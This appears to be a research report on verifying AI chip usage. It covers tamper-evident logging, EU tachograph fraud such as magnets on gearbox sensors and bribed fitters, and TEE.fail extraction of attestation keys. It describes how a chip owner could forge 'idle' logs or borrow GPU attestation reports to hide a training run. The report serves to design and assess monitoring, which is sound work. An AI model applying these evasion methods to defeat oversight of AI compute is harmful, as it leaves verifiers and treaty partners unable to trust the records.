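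Abela, Colombo and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Verification for Trustworthy Computing*, adapted SealFS, a file system that authenticates log files on the computer itself. It uses a long random keystream that a separate hardware module generates in advance, and the verifier keeps a copy elsewhere. They allow the attacker complete control of the computer, possibly including physical access, and assume only that the module keeps its secrets, even if tampering makes it stop working, much like Johnston's anti-evidence seals. The verifier can then authenticate every log entry from when the computer started until the attacker gained full privileges.

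A forward-secure logger protects an entry only after sealing it, so any delay between an event and its seal leaves the entry exposed. Most break-ins leave entries, because the intruder has to run programs and exploit a flaw before gaining full control. Ordinary loggers queue these entries and process them a little later. In 2020 Riccardo Paccagnella and colleagues showed that an intruder could gain control quickly enough to alter entries still in the queue.

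*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) presents Nitro, a logging system built to close this gap. Nitro seals each entry immediately, inside the kernel (the core of the operating system). It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, pre-checked programs in the kernel, so administrators do not have to modify or rebuild the kernel.

Nitro and the auditor start with the same secret state S and key K. For each new entry, Nitro computes

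new tag = old tag ⊕ MAC(K, entry)

where ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit. A function F then turns the state into three new values: the next state F(S, 0), the next key F(S, 1) and a mask F(S, 2). Nitro overwrites the old state and key at once. From time to time it also saves the current tag to disk, encrypted by combining it with the mask.

Flaws in two earlier systems explain why Nitro saves only some tags and encrypts them. KennyLoggings stored a readable tag for every entry. An intruder could delete recent entries and present an older tag that matched the rest, and Zhao and colleagues show that this attack always succeeds. QuickLog2 stored no intermediate tags, so one altered entry made the whole log fail verification without revealing which entry had changed. With Nitro, the auditor recomputes the encrypted tags and finds the last one that matches. Entries up to that tag are genuine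 if they were sealed before the break-in.

Each processor core has its own key and tag, so cores can seal entries in parallel. On the 36-core test machine, the secrets took up about 1.2 kilobytes, compared with 3.2 megabytes of precomputed keys in KennyLoggings. Smaller secrets give an attacker less to steal through leaks in timing or memory use.

Loggers also lose entries under heavy load. Zhao and colleagues ran each system 30 times on seven heavy workloads. The table gives the average share of log entries lost on three of those workloads. eAudit is a fast logger without tamper evidence.

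| Workload | QuickLog2 | eAudit | Nitro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated mail server | 93.9% | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| Program that calls read and write | 98.0% | 4.9% | 2.2% |
| Compiling the Linux kernel | 30.9% | 0% | 0% |

QuickLog2 also added between 16 and 895 percent to the processor time of the workloads. For Nitro, Zhao and colleagues report improvements of 10 to 25 times in the stress tests and 2 to 10 times with ordinary applications such as a web browser. A variant, Nitro-R, saves more time by dropping repeated entries before sealing. They report an average extra saving of 34 percent in their introduction, but 24 percent for the stress tests and 11 percent for ordinary applications in their detailed results.

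An AI chip that writes one entry an hour doesn't need this speed, but one that records every job or every transfer between chips might. Losing even 2 percent of entries would then matter, because the owner could blame a missing entry on the workload.

Zhao and colleagues also replayed two known attacks 20 times each. Nitro reported the tampering every time and recovered the unmodified entries. Two attacks are a small test, and most of the assurance comes from a mathematical proof, which assumes that the underlying MAC is secure and that the intruder cannot read secrets in kernel memory before gaining full control.

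Nitro still leaves the log on the compromised machine's disk, where the intruder can alter or delete anything the auditor has not yet collected. Zhao and colleagues therefore argue that recovering the unmodified entries is most useful if the logger also sends entries to storage that cannot be rewritten. They cite HardLog, which uses a separate small computer for such storage. They acknowledge that software alone cannot prevent an intruder from wiping the disk.

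### When the key is taken

Like Crosby and Wallach's logs, all these designs assume that the machine was honest for some period. Schneier and Kelsey call their machine untrusted but write that it "isn't generally expected to be compromised". Kelsey warned in a 2006 email that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written" (quoted in Travis H., *Interesting bit of a quote*, 2006).

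The owner of an AI chip fully controls the server around it from the day the chip arrives. If the logger runs on that server, as Nitro does, there is no period before the takeover for forward security to protect. A logger inside the chip might have such a period, lasting until the owner extracted the key.

Suppose a chip writes one log entry at the end of every hour, changes its key each time, and sends its log head to an outsider every midnight. At 15:30 on day 40, somebody extracts the current key. The log then has 951 entries, 936 from the first 39 days and 15 from day 40. The table shows what that person can do with the key, what they could do if the chip never changed its key, and what an owner could do after copying the first key before the chip wrote anything.

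| Entries | One fixed key, taken on day 40 | Hourly keys, taken on day 40 | Hourly keys, first key copied before entry 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 936 (days 1 to 39) | Nothing, because outsiders hold the heads | Nothing | Write anything until midnight on each day, but change nothing afterwards |
| 937 to 951 (day 40, before 15:30) | Rewrite them until midnight | Delete them, but not alter them | Rewrite them until midnight |
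| 952 onwards | Write anything | Write anything | Write anything |

With daily anchoring, hourly keys protect only 15 more entries than a fixed key would, and could never protect more than an extra day's worth. Without anchoring, a thief with a fixed key could rewrite the entire log, while hourly keys would still protect all 951 entries from alteration. Forward security is therefore most useful for a chip that rarely reports to anyone, such as one whose log an inspector collects once a year.

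A thief who deletes the 15 entries can't write replacements, because the chip has erased their keys. The verifier would see a gap between entry 936 and the next valid entry, 952, which the thief would have to blame on a crash. The midnight anchor then fixes whatever the thief has written since 15:30 as firmly as it fixed the previous day's genuine entries.

The second column also assumes that the verifier knows when the theft took place, which may not be true. Schneier and Kelsey concede that an attack may leave no entry, and that an attacker could log a fake attack hours after the real one. A verifier who believed the fake entry would trust several hours of forged ones. They therefore want the machine to record tampering attempts in entries that a successful attacker cannot remove. On a chip, a sensor that detected someone opening the package could write such an entry. The sensor would have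 to write it, and the chip would have to move on to the next key, before the attacker got the current key.

The log's security depends on when someone takes the key, not on who takes it, so an owner who breaks into the chip on day 40 is in the same position as any other intruder who breaks in that day. Good physical protection could therefore give a verifier several months of entries that the owner cannot rewrite, although researchers have extracted keys from protected chips.

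An owner who copied the first key can hash it repeatedly to get every later key, even after the chip erases its own old keys. The owner can also use the same secrets to recompute the aggregate tags, Nitro's encrypted tags and the slow key that protects against crashes, so none of these help. If nobody outside holds a log head, the owner can write a new log for all 40 days that passes every check.

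The 39 anchored heads prevent this, but they guarantee less than they would for an uncompromised chip. On day 12 the owner can wait until just before midnight, write whatever 24 entries suit them and send the resulting head. That head proves only that the owner had chosen those entries by the end of day 12. If the chip anchored every hour, the owner would have an hour to decide instead of a day.

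Frequent anchoring is cheap. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) measured its cost for *Agent Flight Recorder*, which logs what AI agents do and publishes 32-byte log heads on a public blockchain. Publishing 1,000 heads, each covering 100 events, cost $2.30. At that price, publishing hourly heads from one log would cost about $20 a year. With a hash tree, a data centre could publish one value for all its chips. But the blockchain shows only that a head exists. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that the operator must still make the underlying entries available under a separate arrangement. An owner could therefore anchor a head and then refuse to produce the entries, so an agreement on chip use would have to treat that refusal as a breach.

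Anchoring can still help expose an owner who cheats from the first day, because the owner has to commit to false figures before knowing what other evidence the verifier will get. If the owner anchors "idle" for 14:00 on day 12, and the verifier later gets power readings that show the building at full load at that time, the owner can no longer change the entry to match. This only works if the verifier has evidence that the owner does not control.

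Schneier and Kelsey also let machines exchange log heads, so that each records the state of the others' logs. Chips in one data centre could do the same. An owner with the keys of all the chips could rewrite their logs together, but could no longer change the heads on any chip that had left the site because the owner sold it or an inspector took it away.

Schneier and Kelsey's design lets the designer adjust how often a machine reports, depending on how often its operators expect a break-in. If attackers took over the machine every minute, it should send its entries at least once a minute. But an owner who copied the first key has broken in permanently, so no reporting rate is fast enough. Even a chip that reported continuously would send only what the owner had chosen to write. Forward-secure logging is therefore a good defence against an intruder who arrives late, but it offers almost nothing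 against an owner who cheats from the first day. A verifier cannot tell from the log which of the two it is dealing with, because an owner with the first key can produce entries and codes exactly like those of an honest chip.

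## The digital tachograph: signed records kept by the people they watch

Haulage firms in the European Union must keep a tachograph in each heavy lorry, a device that logs speed, distance and whether the driver is driving, resting or doing other work, and signs the record. Police and transport inspectors use the record to enforce limits on driving time, which are meant to prevent serious crashes caused by tired drivers. The firm earns nothing from a lorry while its driver rests, so the firm and the driver may both want the record to be wrong.

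A haulage firm owns its lorries, keeps them in its yard and chooses the garage that services them. An AI company that planned to cheat from the day its chips arrived would be in a similar position. Digital tachographs became compulsory in new vehicles on 1 May 2006, so there are two decades of experience with them. Older tachographs draw a trace on a waxed paper disc, which the driver changes every day.

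### From the gearbox to the signature

The record starts with a motion sensor screwed into the gearbox. Colak, Bishop and colleagues describe how it works in *Cryptographic security mechanisms of the next generation digital tachograph system* (2012), written for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's research body. In most models, the sensor detects small changes in a magnetic field as a toothed ring turns, and sends pulses along a cable to the vehicle unit in the cab. The pulses arrive faster as the lorry speeds up.

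The pulses are unprotected, so somebody could splice a device into the cable and remove some of them. To catch this, the sensor and the vehicle unit each count the pulses. The unit regularly sends the sensor a random value, and the sensor returns it with its own count, encrypted with a key stored only in the two devices. If the sensor has counted 10,000 pulses and the unit only 7,000, something on the cable has removed the rest. According to the Norwegian Public Roads Administration's *Digital tachographs*, the unit also records attempts to tamper with the cable or insert equipment into it.

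The consolidated regulation on EUR-Lex (2024) defines a vehicle unit as including a processor, a memory, a clock, a printer, a display and two card readers. The unit keeps about a year of driver activity, but second-by-second speed for only the last 24 hours. It also logs faults, power cuts, calibrations and changes to the clock.

Drivers, firms, inspectors and mechanics each have their own kind of smart card. A driver card identifies the driver and holds at least 28 days of their hours. A firm uses a company card to download its data and lock it against other firms. Inspectors use a control card to read everything. A workshop card, valid for one year, lets an approved mechanic (a fitter) calibrate the unit.

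Each unit and card has its own pair of keys for RSA, a public-key signature method. A national authority certifies the public keys, and a European authority certifies the national authorities' keys, so an inspector can check a signature from any member state. The unit signs its data when somebody downloads them.

The fitter also pairs the sensor with the unit. Each vehicle unit holds half of a master key, and each workshop card holds the other half. When the fitter inserts the card, the unit combines the halves, checks that the sensor is genuine and sets up a new key with it. That key can stay in use for up to two years. The fitter then puts a physical seal on the sensor.

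### Anderson's forecast

In the late 1990s the EU was still working from prototypes built under a project called Tachosmart. The British government commissioned Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher at Cambridge, to study the plans, as the trade magazine Commercial Motor reported in May 1998. Anderson's *On the Security of Digital Tachographs* starts from a survey of 1,060 convictions for offences involving the old paper tachographs.

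| Type of offence | Share of 854 driver convictions | Share of 206 operator convictions |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse of procedures, with no tampering | 68% | 71% |
| Tampering with the power, pulses, cables or seals | 25% | 21% |
| Tampering with the instrument itself | 5% | 7% |
| Radio-controlled devices and similar | 5 convictions | 1 conviction |

In a common procedural fraud called ghosting, a firm makes two drivers look like four. In Anderson's example, a firm sends a lorry each way between Dundee and Southampton every day. The journey takes about ten hours, which is too long for one driver to make daily. Two drivers meet halfway, swap lorries, put in fresh charts and drive home. Each driver's charts appear to show a night's rest in the middle, although every chart is a true record of one lorry's movements.

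Tampering often needed help from fitters. Some took bribes to wind the seal's wire the wrong way, so that it loosened instead of breaking when someone unscrewed the sensor. Others set the instrument to show about 90 percent of the true speed.

The radio-controlled devices let a driver lower the recorded speed from a key fob and restore it at once. Anderson thought they were much more common than six convictions suggested, because officers could rarely find them. A lorry with a hidden device also had an intact seal and appeared to be correctly calibrated, which counted against the police radar evidence in court. Officers usually detected tampering when the records showed an impossible journey, such as a trip from Dundee to Southampton of only 600 kilometres.

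Anderson expected criminals to forge the new smart cards on a large scale. Pay-television pirates had already opened such cards with laboratory equipment costing about 150,000 ecu (the forerunner of the euro), and the broadcaster BSkyB had to replace all its cards about once a year. In the Tachosmart prototypes, the workshop, operator and inspector cards contained only secrets shared across the whole system. The driver card's layout had no room for signature keys, so Anderson concluded that its "digital signature" was a secret-key tag. Anyone who extracted the shared secret could have made any type of card and forged any record.

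He also predicted that people would cheat the system as a whole without breaking its cryptography. Firms would run one old lorry and one new one, splitting a driver's hours between a paper chart and a card. Drivers would destroy cards with inconvenient records, since the rules allowed them to drive for 15 days without a card. Inspectors would lose the detailed speed trace that often made them suspicious. The plans also did nothing about attacks on the sensor's seal.

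### What happened after 2006

The forecast of mass card forgery seems to have been wrong, at least for the design the EU adopted. Each driver card had its own key pair, so opening one no longer revealed a secret shared by all. Colak and colleagues reported in 2012 that authorities still certified the ageing equipment, on condition that nobody had defeated its security in practice. Drivers who wanted a second card could get a genuine one by borrowing it from a friend who seldom drove heavy lorries, or by applying in two countries from two addresses. Member states set up a shared database to catch double applications, but it could miss a driver who left out a middle name in one country.

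Anderson's forecast about mixed fleets was correct. By 2008 about 20 percent of vehicles had digital tachographs. This was somewhat more than normal replacement would explain, so some firms may have bought them early because the digital devices made cheating easier. Firms working across borders could legally keep paper tachographs in older vehicles until the end of 2024.

He had also correctly predicted that drivers would destroy cards and that digital records would lose detail. Static electricity ruins perhaps 1 percent of cards a year, so it is hard to prosecute a driver whose card fails occasionally. A verifier of computer logs has similar trouble telling faked crashes from real ones. As for detail, experienced inspectors could often sense from a paper chart that something was wrong, but a digital unit reports only whether there was an infringement.

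Anderson's gravest warning was that a breakdown in control could cost hundreds of lives. This is difficult to test because nobody has collected comparable fraud figures for paper and digital tachographs. British officials thought that impossible journeys were about as easy to spot as before, but that the new tampering devices were harder to find.

### A magnet on the sensor

The best-known fraud against digital tachographs uses a magnet. The gearbox sensor detects small magnetic changes, and a strong magnet beside it can hide them. The sensor then sends no pulses, and the lorry appears to be parked.

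The trade site trans.info's *Lorry ‘rested’ while driving* describes a recent example from north-west Spain. Guardia Civil officers stopped a lorry near Santiago because its tachograph showed rest, although they had just seen it moving. They found a magnet near the gearbox. An authorised technical centre confirmed that the unit recorded rest with the magnet in place and worked normally without it. The Guardia Civil reported both the driver and the firm's manager for suspected forgery, which can carry six months to three years in prison.

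The cryptography works correctly in this fraud. The magnet keeps the sensor from detecting movement, so neither the sensor's count nor the vehicle unit's increases. The two counts agree, and the unit signs a false entry with its genuine key. The design protects the cable between sensor and unit, where cheats in the 1990s inserted their devices, but the magnet acts on the sensor itself.

In 2010, *Commercial Motor* printed a remark that nobody had predicted how easily a simple magnet could corrupt a digital tachograph. Anderson had not mentioned magnets, but he had warned that the sensor was exposed. According to Central Motorway Police Group figures in the magazine, officers found some form of tampering on 30 percent of the foreign lorries in targeted checks in early 2010. They had picked out lorries they already suspected, so the share among all lorries was presumably much lower. The head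 of the Road Haulage Association said British drivers rarely used magnets.

Some drivers later used a more elaborate device, moving the genuine sensor out of the gearbox and into a box that imitated the gearbox. Electronics in the box passed on the real movement or suppressed it on command. The sensor encrypted its readings as usual, whether or not they matched the real movement.

Recent official figures are much larger, but they cover breaches of the driving and rest rules in general, so they do not show how common tampering is. The European Commission counted about 3.03 million offences in 2021 and 2022, up from 2.25 million in the previous report, and 83 percent of the vehicles checked at the roadside had digital tachographs. These totals can also rise because officers check more lorries or read the records better. In March 2018 Britain allowed officers to fine drivers on the spot for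 past offences visible in their records, and the number of fines rose nearly tenfold.

### Comparing the gearbox with satellites

A 2009 EU law required member states to check for manipulation devices. To counter the magnet, the EU also required a second source of motion data in new vehicles from October 2012. The smart tachograph, compulsory in new vehicles from 15 June 2019, added a satellite receiver that gives the unit an independent measure of speed. The unit also records the lorry's position at the start and end of the working day and after every three hours of driving.

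The unit compares the two speeds at least every 10 seconds. It takes the 30 differences from the last five minutes, discards the six largest and averages the other 24. If the average is above 10 km/h, it records a "vehicle motion conflict" for an inspector to find. Discarding the largest differences prevents a brief error from causing a false record.

Suppose a lorry travels at 80 km/h while a magnet holds the gearbox reading at zero, and the unit recalculates every 10 seconds. Each new difference is 80 km/h. The unit discards the first six. After ten, it averages the other four with twenty that are near zero, which gives about 13 km/h, so it would record the conflict after roughly 100 seconds.

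Borio, Cano and Baldini (2018), in *Speed Consistency in the Smart Tachograph*, tested this procedure at the JRC. They fitted three cars with satellite receivers and collected more than ten hours of speed data on the campus and on Italian motorways. There were no false alarms, and on the campus the averages stayed below 1 km/h. A motorway tunnel of about 670 metres cut off the satellite speed for 28 seconds without affecting the result. When the researchers artificially lengthened the gap, the average did not start to rise for about a minute. A very long tunnel could therefore cause a false alarm, unless the unit ignores readings taken without a signal.

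They also altered the data to imitate fraud. Delaying one set of speeds pushed the average over the limit after about 6 seconds on the campus and 10 on the motorway, so replaying a recording of another journey would probably fail. Making one speed slightly lower than the other was harder to detect. The limit allowed a discrepancy of about 10 percent at a motorway average of 110 km/h, and about 30 percent at 33 km/h. A driver could use this margin to hide some speeding, but not a whole shift, because the lorry would still appear to be moving.

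The results support the test's design, though they come from the Commission's own researchers, who used cars rather than lorries and left dense city traffic for later work. The results also do not cover a driver who falsifies both sources, which Borio and colleagues argue is much harder because the two speeds have to agree throughout the journey. Faking a rest may be easier, since two readings of zero always agree. A driver could produce one with a magnet and the other with a satellite signal recorded from a parked vehicle.

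Authenticated satellite signals should make this harder. The second version of the smart tachograph, compulsory in new vehicles from 21 August 2023, can use signed messages from Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system. But the service was not ready in time. The first units had to work without it until a workshop upgraded them, according to the *TRACE 2 Enforcement Guidance Document on Regulation (EU) No 165/2014* (CORTE, ETF, IRU and SQUARIS Consultants, 2023), a guide written for the Commission. The receiver also has to reject recordings of genuine signals, even though their signatures are valid.

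The EU made firms in international transport replace their old tachographs, because rules for new vehicles alone would have left those devices on the road for years. According to EU Reporter, the deadlines were 31 December 2024 for paper and first-generation digital units and 18 August 2025 for the first smart version. The requirement extended to vans over 2.5 tonnes in international transport on 1 July 2026.

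### Questions from the roadside

Officers at the roadside can also query a smart tachograph by radio without stopping the lorry. The tachograph sends back a short list of values, which officers need a control card to decrypt. The list includes the number plate, any motion conflict, sensor fault or driving without a valid card, the number of power cuts in the last ten days, the latest clock change and the latest attempt to breach the unit's security. The second version of the smart tachograph adds driving times for the day, the week and the fortnight.

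The guide by CORTE, ETF, IRU and SQUARIS Consultants says that the query is only a way of choosing which lorries to stop, and that officers must confirm the information in a full check. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2024)405* (2024) describe it the same way. Police forces had until 18 August 2024 to get readers, five years after the first lorries began carrying the transmitters.

A remote query helps most when the unit has detected something wrong. If a driver has falsified every source of motion data, the lorry's reply shows no problem, and the lorry may be less likely to be stopped than before. Evidence from outside the lorry can still expose the fraud. British inspectors compare samples of logged journeys with records from the national network of number-plate cameras, and look more closely at firms whose records do not match. Italian prosecutors have used motorway toll records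 to show that drivers were speeding.

### Workshops and fitters

Cross-checks do not remove the need for trustworthy fitters, who pair the sensors, set the calibration and apply the seals. A fitter can also use a workshop card to destroy evidence. For example, winding a unit's clock back by two days makes the entries for those days unreadable.

Each workshop card is issued to one fitter and has a PIN, which the authorities post directly to the fitter. Colak and colleagues considered the PIN weak protection. The vehicle unit sent it to the card unencrypted and did not authenticate the card's reply, so somebody with a stolen card could get past the PIN check.

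Britain also requires a criminal records check before it issues a workshop card, but a convicted owner can sometimes get around this by setting up a new firm behind a nominee director. The vehicle unit permanently logs each new pairing with a sensor, which should expose a fitter who makes too many. One model, however, used the same code for a new pairing as for a power cut.

### Ageing keys

By 2012 the cryptography was out of date. Colak and colleagues found that the system relied on 1024-bit RSA keys, which researchers expected an academic team to be able to break by around 2016, and on the hash function SHA-1, which the US standards agency no longer considered strong enough. The original rules included no way to replace either, and no procedure for a lost or stolen European root key.

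The motion sensors had a more serious weakness, because they all depended on the same master key and there was no plan for changing it. Anyone who obtained both halves of the key, one from a workshop card and one from a vehicle unit, could clone sensors or pair them without a workshop. If the key leaked, nobody could have traced the source. Driver cards had a similar problem. Anyone with the private key of a single vehicle unit could alter the data on any driver card, with no time limit.

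Another flaw was that the vehicle unit signed its downloaded data in blocks, most of which had no time-stamp. A firm could combine blocks from downloads made at different times and present them as one file, leaving out a list of faults or a whole day of driving, and every signature would still be valid. A hash chain across the blocks, with a signed head, would have revealed the gap. Colak and colleagues found no evidence that anybody had used this trick, probably because roadside officers download data directly from the unit.

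The smart tachograph brought stronger cryptography. It also ended the use of certificates without an expiry date, a vulnerability listed in the EU act on EU Monitor. Firms now have to replace a vehicle unit after 15 years. The new units still accept first-generation driver cards, so the old methods will disappear only as those cards expire.

The tachograph had weak keys for years, but cheats still preferred magnets, borrowed cards and bribed fitters. A magnet was cheap and produced a record with a genuine signature, so there was little reason to attack the key. In 1998 a typical British fine for falsifying a record was £200, and even a large fraud gained a firm only some extra hours of driving. Designers of chip logs should likewise expect attackers to start with the counters and the people who install and service them. But a state hiding a forbidden training run would have far more to gain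 than a haulage firm, and could afford to attack the signing key as well.

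## Signing keys taken from machines the attacker owns

In October 2025, researchers showed they could extract signing keys from current server processors with less than $1,000 of equipment. They had physical access to the machines, as the owner of an AI chip would. A state or large company that wants to hide a training run could easily afford this, so designers of chip logs need to work out which keys are exposed and how much someone could do with a stolen one.

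### How a GPU gets its key

Most AI chips in data centres are GPUs (graphics processing units) made by Nvidia. Each recent data-centre GPU has its own keys, so that a customer who rents one can check from a distance that it is genuine and runs approved firmware. Nvidia has published little about how this works. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced it together by intercepting messages between an H100 and its software and comparing what they saw with Nvidia's patents. The GPU gets its keys in four steps:

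1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a secret called the device identity key into tiny fuses on the chip. Every GPU has a different one, and nobody can change it afterwards. Only a security processor inside the GPU can read it.
2. Nvidia issues a device identity certificate for the matching public key.
3. When the GPU starts, it checks Nvidia's signatures on its firmware and hashes the firmware. It then mixes the hashes with its fused secret to derive a second key, the attestation key.
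4. The GPU certifies the attestation key with its device identity key, and from then on signs its attestation reports with the attestation key.

A verifier receives each report with a chain of five certificates, which cover the attestation key, the device, the authority that provisioned it, the GPU model and, at the top, Nvidia. The verifier uses its own copy of the Nvidia certificate, because a compromised driver could supply a false one, and checks with an online Nvidia service whether any certificate has been revoked. The report contains 64 records, each with a hash of a component such as the firmware or its settings. The verifier compares the hashes with values Nvidia has approved.

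The attestation key depends on the firmware, so it changes with each version. If a thief gets only the attestation key for one version, the verifier can reject it by requiring newer firmware. But a thief who gets the fused secrets can derive and certify the key for any version.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract the seed from which AMD's EPYC Milan server processors derive their attestation keys. An attacker with this seed can falsely prove to a verifier that a machine is fully updated.

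### TEE.fail

The October 2025 attack targeted trusted execution environments, or TEEs. A TEE is a protected area of a processor that keeps a program's code and data secret from the rest of the computer, including its operating system and administrators. It also produces attestation reports. Intel's versions are SGX and TDX, AMD's is SEV-SNP, and Nvidia's version for GPUs is Confidential Computing.

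The attack in *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company van Schaik, required physical access to the server and control of its operating system. The researchers built their equipment from parts that hobbyists can buy second-hand, whereas earlier researchers had estimated that such equipment would cost about $170,000. Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, reports that the attack takes three minutes and that one version of the equipment fits in a briefcase. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review by an employee of Ritual, a blockchain company that uses this hardware, puts the time at about 15 minutes.

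The results differed by manufacturer.

| | What the researchers obtained | What they could then do |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX and TDX | The key that certifies a machine's attestation keys, from machines that Intel's checks rated fully up to date | Sign any SGX or TDX report they liked, on any computer |
| AMD SEV-SNP (Zen 5 processors) | Signing keys belonging to a program inside a protected virtual machine, but not AMD's attestation key | Sign as that program |
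| Nvidia Confidential Computing | No key, only a genuine report from a GPU in another computer | Pass the GPU check while running the work without protection |

The forged Intel reports passed the standard checks, and according to the Ritual review, even one with nonsensical measurements verified at Intel's highest trust level. Chuang and colleagues also showed that a dishonest operator could join BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, and read its secret settings. Goodin notes that they ran these attacks on copies of the services, not on the live networks.

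The Nvidia result did not require a stolen GPU key, because Nvidia's reports showed that a genuine GPU had answered but did not tie it to the virtual machine presenting the report. The researchers could therefore borrow a report from a GPU elsewhere, and they noted that they did not need to own one. With borrowed reports and their forged Intel reports, they ran a chatbot interface and a programming notebook unprotected while both passed Nvidia's attestation. The owner of a logged chip could use the same gap to present reports from an idle GPU in place of reports from one that was training.

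### Outside the threat model

The three manufacturers responded that they had never promised to stop such attacks. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that physical attacks like this are out of scope. Intel had already declined to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw, for two similar attacks on older processors. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Nvidia told Goodin that physical controls and those in Intel TDX reduce the risk to its GPUs.

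These limits were easy to miss. Goodin found that Nvidia had advertised protection against "anyone with physical access to the servers", and that more than a dozen other organisations had made similarly confusing or false claims. A regulator who relied on the marketing would have trusted the keys as evidence even when the machine's owner was the attacker, a case the manufacturers' own threat models exclude.

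*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a technical primer, explains the reasoning behind the limit. In a cloud, one company usually owns the building and runs the hypervisor, the software that manages customers' virtual machines. The TEE is designed to protect customers from attacks the company could make through the hypervisor, but its design assumes the company won't attack the hardware. This can make sense for a large cloud provider, whose business would suffer if it attacked its customers. A verifier has no such reason to trust an AI company that owns its data centre, because the company would be reporting on itself.

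Little had changed on the hardware side by the autumn of 2026. The weakness is in how server processors encrypt their memory, and Intel told the TEE.fail researchers that no update can change this. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes waiting for a robust hardware fix as unrealistic. Intel once sold personal computer processors with memory encryption that resisted such attacks, but discontinued that design partly because it was slow.

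Standards bodies have begun to work on part of the problem. The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM Active Interposer Mitigation Guidance for Data Centers* (2026), still a draft in May, describes a technique against attackers who physically tamper with the connection between a computer's main processor and its TPM, a separate chip that stores measurements of the start-up software and attests to them. The guidance is for TPMs rather than AI chips.

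### Invented records

An owner who has a chip's key can write a second log on an ordinary computer, with an "idle" entry for every hour, while the real chip trains a model. The second log's hashes, signatures and certificates all verify.

A verifier would normally use attestation to confirm that a chip is running the approved logging firmware, but an owner who has stolen the attestation key can sign the approved measurements whatever firmware the chip is running.

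Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) built a system, *PAL\*M*, that depends on such a key. It uses Intel TDX and an Nvidia H100 to produce signed evidence of which data and model went into a training or inference job, and it slows common operations by less than 11 percent. They checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on cryptographic protocols. The guarantee holds only if nothing except the attestation mechanism can use the signing key, and it doesn't cover attacks on the memory connection or physical swapping of GPUs. TEE.fail used an attack excluded by *PAL\*M* to obtain the certifying key from a TDX machine, so an owner who repeated it could sign evidence for a small, permitted training run that never took place.

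A log signed inside the GPU may be safer than one signed by the server's main processor. TEE.fail did not extract a GPU's key, and a GPU's memory is in the same package as the chip, where it is harder to reach than memory in a slot. Gu and colleagues write that opening the package is difficult and likely to destroy the chip, but they were explaining why Nvidia's threat model excludes such attacks and did not try one. A state laboratory with spare chips could lose several while learning to open the package.

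### One key for each device

If every device has its own key, stealing one key should expose only one device. This is an improvement on the tachograph's motion sensors, which all depended on a single master key. But separate keys help only if the verifier keeps a list of the devices it expects reports from. A verifier that accepts any report with a valid certificate chain could accept any number of reports signed with one stolen Intel key. Goodin notes that an attacker could even pass off another manufacturer's processor as a protected Intel machine.

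With a list, the owner needs a separate key for each device whose log it wants to falsify. Suppose 10,000 listed servers each sign their own log and an attack takes 15 minutes per server. Extracting all the keys would take 2,500 hours, or about six weeks for ten people. That is a nuisance but not much of a barrier, though someone on the team might reveal the attack.

Chuang and colleagues suggest that users could accept only particular processors known to be in physically secure places. Similarly, the Ritual review found that every blockchain network that published a response to the attacks either already admitted only approved operators or began to do so.

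Any copies of the keys that the manufacturer keeps are a further risk for treaty partners. The review's author thinks Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root key material for the processors they ship, but calls this speculative. If so, a government could order the manufacturer to hand over the keys of particular machines. Simmons found the same problem with treaty seismographs. A rival state that distrusts the manufacturer's government would want a second signature from a key it installed itself.

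### Revocation

When a manufacturer learns that a thief has a key, it can revoke the key's certificate, and verifiers that check for revocation will reject new reports signed with that key. Nvidia's system includes this check. Intel (2026) documents a service that examines a server's processor and up to eight Nvidia GPUs in one request and lists the revocation status of each GPU's certificate. In the sample result, the certificate chain for each GPU's report expires on 31 December 9999, so in practice it stays valid unless revoked.

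A stolen key can be revoked only after someone discovers the theft, and an owner who stole the key from their own chip will not report it. Revoking the keys of all vulnerable processors is possible but would also cut off honest users, who cannot remove the weakness without replacing the hardware. The Intel machines in the TEE.fail tests had the highest trust rating when the researchers took their keys.

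Nvidia also controls the revocation data. Intel's service can check GPU reports with software that runs locally, but that software still gets the revocation status from Nvidia. A foreign regulator would therefore depend on an American company to know which keys are still valid.

Revoking a key also casts doubt on the records it signed earlier. Suppose a manufacturer revokes a chip's key on day 200 because somebody stole it on day 150. The entries from the first 149 days may be genuine, but the thief could have forged others after the theft and dated them day 100. If outsiders signed receipts for the log heads and the date of the theft is known, the verifier can keep every entry covered by a receipt from before day 150 and reject the rest. Without receipts, the verifier has to doubt the whole log unless it was forward-secure.

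Under Intel's proposed Platform Ownership Endorsement, the company that runs a server signs an identifier for the processor to confirm that it has possession of the machine. A factory reset replaces the identifier, so any endorsement of the old one stops matching. According to the Ritual review, the tools for this had not yet shipped, and AMD has announced nothing equivalent. A reset would not stop an owner from attacking the machine again, so it would be more useful if an inspector watched the reset and the server then stayed under guard.

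### Challenges, sessions and counters

Three cheaper measures deal with reports that are genuine but old, or that come from the wrong machine, but none of them stops an owner who has the signing key.

A fresh challenge, a random number that the device must include in its signed report, stops an owner from replaying an old report. Intel's combined service returns the number with each GPU's result, so the verifier can check for a match. But a borrowed GPU elsewhere can also answer a new challenge. Machines with honest owners may also miss a challenge. Intel warns that if Nvidia's service is slow, the random number may expire before the check has finished.

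A verifier can guard against borrowed reports by requiring each signed report to contain something unique to its connection with the machine, so that a report made for one connection is useless on another. *PAL\*M* goes part of the way by including the GPU's report in the evidence that the main processor signs. *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, from Anjuna, which sells confidential-computing software, explains that a verifier cannot reliably tie a report to an encrypted connection if the machine produces the report while that connection is still being set up. Anjuna recommends producing it afterwards. In either case, someone who holds the signing key can forge a report that includes the correct session value.

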